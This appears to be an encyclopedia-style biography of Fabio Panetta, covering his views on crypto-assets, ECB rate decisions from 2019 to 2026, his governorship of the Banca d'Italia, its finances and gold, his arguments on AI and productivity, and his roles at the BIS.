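Panetta's opposition to crypto-assets followed from the same view of money. Unbacked crypto-assets such as bitcoin give the holder no claim on anyone, and he told Parliament in June 2022 that they could not function as money because their prices were unstable and transactions were slow and costly. Two months earlier, in a speech at Columbia University called *For a few cryptos more*, he had compared the market to the Wild West and warned that it was larger than the American subprime mortgage market was before the 2008 crisis. After the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, he argued that regulators should treat speculation in unbacked crypto-assets as gambling.

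Stablecoins are crypto-assets whose issuers try to keep their price fixed, usually at one dollar. Panetta objected that holders might all rush to cash in at once. TerraUSD, which failed in May 2022, had no reserve of ordinary assets. Its holders could exchange each coin for a dollar's worth of a sister token, Luna, which the system created on demand. When holders lost confidence, they swapped so many coins that the supply of Luna soared, its price collapsed and TerraUSD lost its support. Panetta asked legislators to keep coins like TerraUSD out of payments and to bar issuers of other stablecoins from holding crypto-assets as reserves.

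Stablecoin companies reply that TerraUSD was a special case. Circle, which issues USDC, holds cash and short-term American government debt in reserve and promises to redeem each coin for a dollar. The distinction is fair, but USDC still suffered a run in March 2023. Its price fell below 90 cents because Circle kept $3.3 billion of its reserves at Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. The price recovered once the American government guaranteed the bank's deposits, so even a well-backed private coin had depended on public support, much as Panetta's argument implied.

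Supporters of bitcoin argue instead that it is a store of value and need not be a convenient means of payment. Anyone who bought it when Panetta was warning against it has done well so far. One bitcoin cost about $17,000 in December 2022, more than $120,000 in October 2025 and, according to Coinlabs's price list, about $78,000 in November 2026. Swings of that size support his view that bitcoin is unfit to serve as money, but they do not settle whether people should be free to speculate on it. The EU's Regulation on Markets in Crypto-Assets, adopted in 2023, was milder on unbacked crypto-assets than he wanted, since it licenses the companies that trade them and does not treat those companies as gambling firms.

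### Monetary policy from the pandemic to the inflation shock

Panetta joined a divided Governing Council. In September 2019 it had cut interest rates and restarted bond purchases against unprecedented internal opposition. Bloomberg's *Schnabel, Panetta Get European Lawmakers’ Nod to Join ECB Board* (2019) reported that, at the hearing in December, Schnabel said she would probably have opposed the new purchases, while Panetta said the ECB should watch for harmful side effects of negative interest rates. This section relies on Panetta's speeches for his later positions, because the ECB does not publish individual members' votes and its accounts of the meetings summarise the arguments without naming the speakers.

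When the pandemic struck in March 2020, investors sold the bonds of indebted countries such as Italy, and borrowing costs there rose much faster than in Germany. The ECB responded with a new bond-buying programme, initially of €750 billion and eventually of up to €1,850 billion. Under its older programme, it bought each country's bonds roughly in proportion to that country's share of the ECB's capital. The new programme let it deviate from those proportions to buy more where markets were under most strain.

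Panetta supported this flexibility. In a speech in September 2020 he argued that doing too much was far less risky than acting too slowly or too timidly. A central bank that has done too much can raise rates later, but companies that close and workers who lose their skills may not recover. The argument is weak in assuming that the central bank will notice in time that it has done too much.

Euro area inflation had reached 4.9% by November 2021, well above the ECB's 2% target, when Panetta gave a speech in Paris called *Patient monetary policy amid a rocky recovery*. He attributed most of the rise to energy prices and disrupted supply. He argued that higher interest rates would not increase the supply of gas and would further squeeze households already made poorer by energy prices. Since rates take a year or more to have their full effect, an increase might be felt only after the shock had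 passed.

The inflation shock grew after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and inflation peaked at 10.6% that October. In September 2021, ECB staff had forecast average inflation of 1.7% for 2022, but it was 8.4%. The war accounts for much of the error, but inflation had already passed 5% in January. Panetta had called for patience based on a view of inflation that most of the Governing Council shared at the time, but that view proved wrong.

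He then argued for raising rates gradually. In *Small steps in a dark room*, a speech four days after the invasion, he compared policymaking under such uncertainty to crossing an unlit room. By contrast, Schnabel argued at the Jackson Hole conference in August 2022 that central banks should act forcefully, because if people came to expect high inflation, bringing it down later would cause much greater losses of output and jobs.

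The Governing Council moved closer to Schnabel's position. It raised rates by half a percentage point in July 2022, then twice by three-quarters of a point. In February 2023 Panetta warned again that large steps, and promises of more to come, were dangerous while so much of the earlier tightening had yet to take effect. The Council raised rates by another half point in March and did not slow to quarter points until May. By September 2023 it had lifted its deposit rate from −0.5% to 4% in ten consecutive steps.

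Inflation had fallen to 2.9% by October 2023, Panetta's last month on the Board. The economy had stagnated but avoided the deep recession feared by those who favoured small steps, which counts in favour of the faster course. Energy prices had also fallen sharply, as he had expected them to eventually, and would have pulled inflation down under either approach. Inflation excluding energy and food is the better test, and it did not peak until March 2023, at 5.7%. By then price rises had spread well beyond the supply shock he had cited to justify patience.

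## Governor of the Banca d'Italia since November 2023

Panetta succeeded Ignazio Visco as Governor on 1 November 2023. He kept a seat on the ECB Governing Council but could no longer vote at every meeting, as Executive Board members do. The governors of the five largest euro economies, including Italy's, share four votes in rotation, so each goes without a vote one month in five.

### The appointment and the question of independence

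A Governor's six-year term can be renewed once. The post had no time limit until December 2005, when Parliament introduced one days after Antonio Fazio resigned over his conduct in contested bank takeovers. EU law protects a sitting Governor from dismissal except for serious misconduct or inability to do the job, so a government's influence lies almost entirely in its choice of candidate.

Giorgia Meloni's cabinet chose Panetta on 27 June 2023, and he gave up the last four years of his ECB term to take the post. The choice looked political to some because the government was attacking the ECB for raising interest rates, and Panetta was one of the best-known opponents of raising them fast. On 28 June, Meloni told Parliament that the rate increases might do more harm than the inflation they were meant to curb. Italian newspapers had also reported that she wanted him as economy minister in 2022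 and that he declined.

If the aim was to soften the ECB's policy, Panetta's move from its Executive Board to the Banca d'Italia achieved little. Italy still had two members on the Governing Council, because Piero Cipollone took Panetta's seat on the board. Visco, the previous governor, had also urged caution about further rate rises. Panetta had argued for small steps since February 2022, eight months before Meloni took office.

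Panetta's early departure from the ECB raises a question about his independence. Board members serve a single long term so that they need not please a possible future employer. Panetta took part in the rate decisions of July and September 2023 after a government that opposed rate rises had chosen him as governor. Nothing suggests that this changed his position, which was already well known, but outsiders cannot check how he voted.

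### The case for rate cuts

By early 2024 inflation had fallen below 3%, while the ECB's deposit rate was still 4%. Panetta wanted the Council to start cutting soon and in small steps. Others preferred to wait for proof that wage growth, then above 4% a year, was slowing.

One argument for cutting rates was that the real interest rate had risen without any action by the Council. As inflation fell from 4.3% in September 2023 to 2.4% in April 2024, the real rate, measured against current inflation, rose from about −0.3% to 1.6%. Panetta also argued that the Council could pause a series of small cuts if inflation picked up again, whereas starting late might force it to cut quickly and unsettle markets.

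| Date | ECB decision | Deposit rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| June to December 2024 | Four cuts of 0.25 points | 3% |
| January to June 2025 | Four cuts of 0.25 points | 2% |
| June 2026 | Rise of 0.25 points | 2.25% |
| September 2026 | Rise of 0.25 points | 2.5% |
| 29 October 2026 | No change | 2.5% |

Inflation settled near 2% in 2025 and wage growth slowed, so events supported this argument better than they had supported his call for patience in 2021. But they do not show that waiting a few more months would have done much harm.

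As interest rates came down, the debate turned to where they should stop. The neutral rate is the interest rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy, and economists call it r-star when they adjust it for inflation. Nobody can observe it, but estimates for the euro area centre on about 2% before adjusting for inflation. In the Financial Times in March 2025, Panetta argued that these estimates become less useful as the actual rate approaches them, because their margin of error is then larger than the remaining gap.

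### The energy shock of 2026

War between the United States and Iran broke out at the end of February 2026 and almost completely closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied gas normally passes. Panetta again faced a shock that both raised prices and weakened the economy. The Council left rates unchanged in March and April.

On 29 May, in Banca d'Italia's *The Governor's Concluding Remarks* (2026), he said that the outlook seemed to call for a "recalibration" of monetary policy. This clearly hinted at a rate rise, although he added that the decision would depend on projections due in June. ECB staff then forecast average inflation of 3.0% for 2026, up from their March forecast of 2.6%, and the Council raised rates by a quarter of a point.

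Panetta explained the decision on 7 July. In *Playing the long game* (2026), he rejected both ignoring a temporary supply shock and reacting as forcefully as in 2022. Demand was weaker and real interest rates were higher than in 2022. Oil prices had risen more than gas prices, and oil shocks tend to have smaller and shorter effects on inflation than gas shocks because gas and electricity enter the costs of so many industries. Europe could also import more liquefied gas and produced more of its electricity from renewable sources.

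These are all reasons for a milder response than in 2022, yet Panetta supported tightening sooner. When he called for patience in 2021, inflation was higher than in May 2026, and the deposit rate was below zero, whereas in May 2026 it was already about neutral. The best explanation he offered is that people remember the last episode of high inflation. Research he cited found that households that have lived through high inflation revise their expectations quickly when prices jump again. Firms also watch their prices more closely than they used to, and digital tools let them change prices faster. If that is right, a central bank has less time to wait. By making this argument, Panetta also tacitly concedes that patience has drawbacks he gave little weight to in 2021.

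A week later Panetta (2026), in *The economic and financial system amidst uncertainty and innovation*, called the June rise "initial and measured", which left room for another. The Council raised rates again in September and then paused, according to dpa-AFX's *ECB Holds Interest Rates Steady As Lagarde Decides To Leave* (2026). Euronews' *ECB holds rates at 2.5%* (2026) put inflation at 3.8% at the time of the pause, almost twice the target.

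Most of the overshoot still comes from energy, which cost 18.9% more in September than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Holds Rates as Annual Euro Area Inflation Reaches 3.8%* (2026). Energy makes up a little under a tenth of what euro-area households buy, so it accounts for about 1.7 percentage points of the 3.8% inflation rate. Other prices rose by a little over 2% on average. By this rough estimate, the shock had not yet spread far, which supports a measured response. The 2022 energy shock took about a year to feed through to other prices, so this one may still spread.

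### The "Great Reconfiguration"

In the July speech, Panetta also argued that geopolitical conflict, artificial intelligence (AI), digital finance, ageing and climate change are altering the economy all at once, which he called the "Great Reconfiguration". This makes it harder for a central bank to tell a temporary fluctuation from a lasting change. It will keep interest rates too high if it mistakes a rise in productivity for a boom, and let inflation build up if it makes the opposite mistake.

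The effect of a rate change may also become less predictable. Savers who can compare banks on a phone will move their deposits more readily, so banks have to pass on rate changes faster. Panetta's research on mergers would lead one to expect this as banks lose local market power. But an older population weakens the effect of rate changes, since pensioners take out fewer mortgages and their spending depends less on interest rates. A company that builds a second supply chain for security reasons will probably go ahead whatever its loan costs.

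He concluded that the Council should test each decision against several scenarios and prefer one that works reasonably well in all of them. The June rise of a quarter of a point fits this description, because the Council could easily reverse it if the strait reopened and would already have begun tightening if it did not. But the speech contains few figures, and choosing decisions that suit every scenario will nearly always lead to a small step. Panetta also recommended small steps in 2022, when larger ones turned out to be needed.

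### Losses, and a return to profit

The Bank made gross losses of €7.1 billion in 2023 and €7.3 billion in 2024, then a gross profit of about €3 billion in 2025, as Panetta told its shareholders in *Address* (2026). The ECB's interest rates explain most of the swing into loss and back to profit.

When the Eurosystem bought bonds in the 2010s and during the pandemic, it paid by crediting commercial banks with reserves. The bonds pay a low fixed rate for years, but banks earn the ECB's deposit rate on their reserves, and the Council can change that rate. For example, a central bank with €100 billion of bonds yielding 1%, funded entirely by reserves, earns €1 billion a year in interest. With the deposit rate at 4%, it pays out €4 billion and loses €3 billion. At 2%, it loses €1 billion, and the loss shrinks further as old bonds mature.

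The Banca d'Italia's figures fit this account. The deposit rate averaged about 3.7% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, while the Bank held roughly €550 billion of bonds bought for monetary policy. If it funded them at about the deposit rate, the fall in the rate accounts for around €8 billion of the total improvement of just over €10 billion. The Bank also pays interest on what it owes the rest of the Eurosystem through TARGET, the system that settles payments between euro countries. That debt fell from €416 billion to €358 billion during 2025, mainly because foreigners bought more Italian securities.

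The losses and the recovery are weak evidence of how well Panetta ran the Bank, because it had forecast before he became Governor that it would return to profit at about this time. It covered most of the losses with more than €11 billion from a provision built up in better years. In each of the two loss-making years it paid its shareholders €340 million, the same as before, from a fund for keeping dividends stable, and these payments emptied the fund. For 2025 the shareholders again received €340 million, and the state received almost €1.3 billion, about twice as much as for 2024.

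### Who owns the gold

Italy has about 2,450 tonnes of gold, the largest national reserve after those of the United States and Germany. The Banca d'Italia holds it and records it on its balance sheet. In late 2025 senators from Meloni's party proposed a law declaring that the gold belonged to the state in the name of the people. The ECB asked the government to reconsider because the proposal's purpose was unclear.

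Parliament passed a softer version with the 2026 budget. Under this version, the reserves that the Bank manages and holds belong to the Italian people, subject to three articles of the EU treaty. These articles forbid central banks from financing governments, give the Eurosystem the task of holding and managing official reserves, and protect central bank independence. Panetta told shareholders that the law changes neither the Bank's accounts nor its tasks.

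That reading seems right as long as the reference to the treaty stands. A government that sold the gold to pay for spending would be using the central bank's assets to finance itself, which the treaty forbids. The temptation to sell has grown, though, as the Bank's gold rose in value by €91 billion in 2025 alone. This gain is not counted in the Bank's profits because accounting rules place it in a separate account that absorbs later falls in the price. The law does help answer a popular suspicion that the gold belongs to the private banks that hold the Bank's shares.

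### The 2026 to 2028 plan

The Bank's strategic plan for 2026 to 2028 concentrates on payments, digital technology and staff. Panetta has reorganised the IT department, and the Bank is building a platform for analysing large amounts of data. It is also helping to build the core of the digital euro and a way to use central bank money to settle trades in securities recorded on distributed ledgers, the technology behind crypto-assets. Its branches are taking on more work in customer protection and anti-money-laundering checks under a reform due to finish by the end of 2026.

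The Governing Board has also changed. Sergio Nicoletti Altimari joined as Deputy Governor in July 2025. Luigi Federico Signorini, the Director General, retired a year early on 31 March 2026. Paolo Angelini succeeded him the next day, and Gian Luca Trequattrini took Angelini's seat. Angelini had modelled capital requirements and monetary policy with Panetta fifteen years earlier.

### Bad loans and bank mergers again

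As Governor, Panetta is applying rules of a kind he once resisted. In 2026 the Bank announced that it would gradually extend the ECB's timetable for provisions against bad loans to cover loans that smaller Italian banks made before 2019. Panetta still called the timetable burdensome for a country with slow courts, but Italian banks now have so few bad loans that stricter rules cost them much less than they would have in 2017.

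Italian banks, insurers and asset managers have also begun a new round of mergers. Panetta says that the market and shareholders should decide the outcome once supervisors have checked that the merged companies will be sound. He warned in May that mergers must not weaken competition in local markets, where households and small firms may have only a few banks to choose from. His research with Focarelli supports that warning.

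### Artificial intelligence

Panetta's main argument about AI concerns productivity. Italian output per hour has grown by only 6% since 2000, compared with 13% to 34% in the other large euro economies, and the working-age population is shrinking. The Bank estimates that AI could add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it spreads slowly and more than one point if it spreads fast. Panetta warned in 2025 that, without productivity gains and at current employment rates, GDP would fall by 11% by 2040, or about 0.7% a year. Slow adoption would offset less than a third of that decline, while fast adoption would more than offset it. According to an endnote to the May remarks, the gains could be larger still because AI can speed up research, including research on AI.

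Surveys suggest that Italian firms are adopting AI quickly but that few use it intensively. Ropele and Tagliabracci, in *The economic impact of artificial intelligence*, found that about 10% of firms with at least 50 employees used AI in 2024 and that nearly 30% planned to within two years. In the Bank's survey in early 2026, 30% of firms used AI but only about 5% used it intensively, and most of those with generative AI used it to write text. Eurostat's figures, which include smaller firms, were 16% for Italy in 2025 and 26% for Germany. The higher estimate depends on firms reorganising their work around AI, and few have done so. Panetta pointed out that Italy was slow to adopt computers in the 1990s and suffered economically for decades as a result. He favours practical help for firms over general subsidies, as do Bellomarini, Bertolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence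 adoption*. He also wants more venture capital, because banks cannot easily take software or research as collateral. He is hopeful about jobs, since 60% of people now do work that did not exist 80 years ago. But Panetta (2026), in *Finance for innovation and artificial intelligence as drivers of development*, also said that change is faster this time, which makes the precedent less reassuring for people who lose their jobs now.

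He has been more guarded about markets and security. In July he warned that the share prices of some chip makers were based on the assumption that exceptional profit margins would last, and that AI companies were borrowing heavily to build data centres. In May he said that the Bank was in contact with leading AI developers. New models find software flaws quickly, and he wanted to use them to protect the Bank's systems and those of Italian lenders. The Next Web's *Bank of Italy says it is talking to the world's big AI firms* instead took the contact as a push for adoption. Italian banks had twice as many cyber incidents between 2023 and 2025 as in the previous three years. The Bank has also started to use AI agents, programs that carry out complex tasks with little supervision, to help draft supervisory rules and support on-site inspections.

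### Chairing the BIS

In 2023 Panetta became chair of the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, which is based at the BIS and sets international standards for payment and settlement systems. One of its main tasks was to help make payments between countries faster and cheaper. The G20 wanted three-quarters of these payments to arrive within an hour by the end of 2027, but the Financial Stability Board, which tracks progress, concluded in 2025 that the world was unlikely to meet the targets on time. The committee can recommend longer opening hours and common data formats, but each country has to change its own systems. Hyun Song Shin, Governor of the Bank of Korea, has chaired the committee since 1 November 2026 (BIS, 2026).

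By then Panetta had a more senior role in Basel, as chair of the BIS board. BIS (2026) announced that the board had elected him for three years from 3 June 2026. He succeeded François Villeroy de Galhau, who was leaving the Bank of France. The board decides the institution's strategy and supervises its management. A separate committee, which answers to a wider group of governors and supervisors, writes the Basel rules on bank capital, so the chair's influence comes mostly from the agenda, the budget and senior appointments.

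Within six months, Panetta's board had to find a new General Manager to run the BIS day to day. On 26 November euro-area leaders chose the current one, Pablo Hernández de Cos, a former governor of the Bank of Spain, to succeed Christine Lagarde, who leaves the ECB in February 2027. Associated Press' *Leaders choose Spain's former central bank head* (2026) described the remaining steps as formalities. Hernández de Cos, whose work Panetta's board has been supervising, will chair the ECB's Governing Council, on which Panetta sits.
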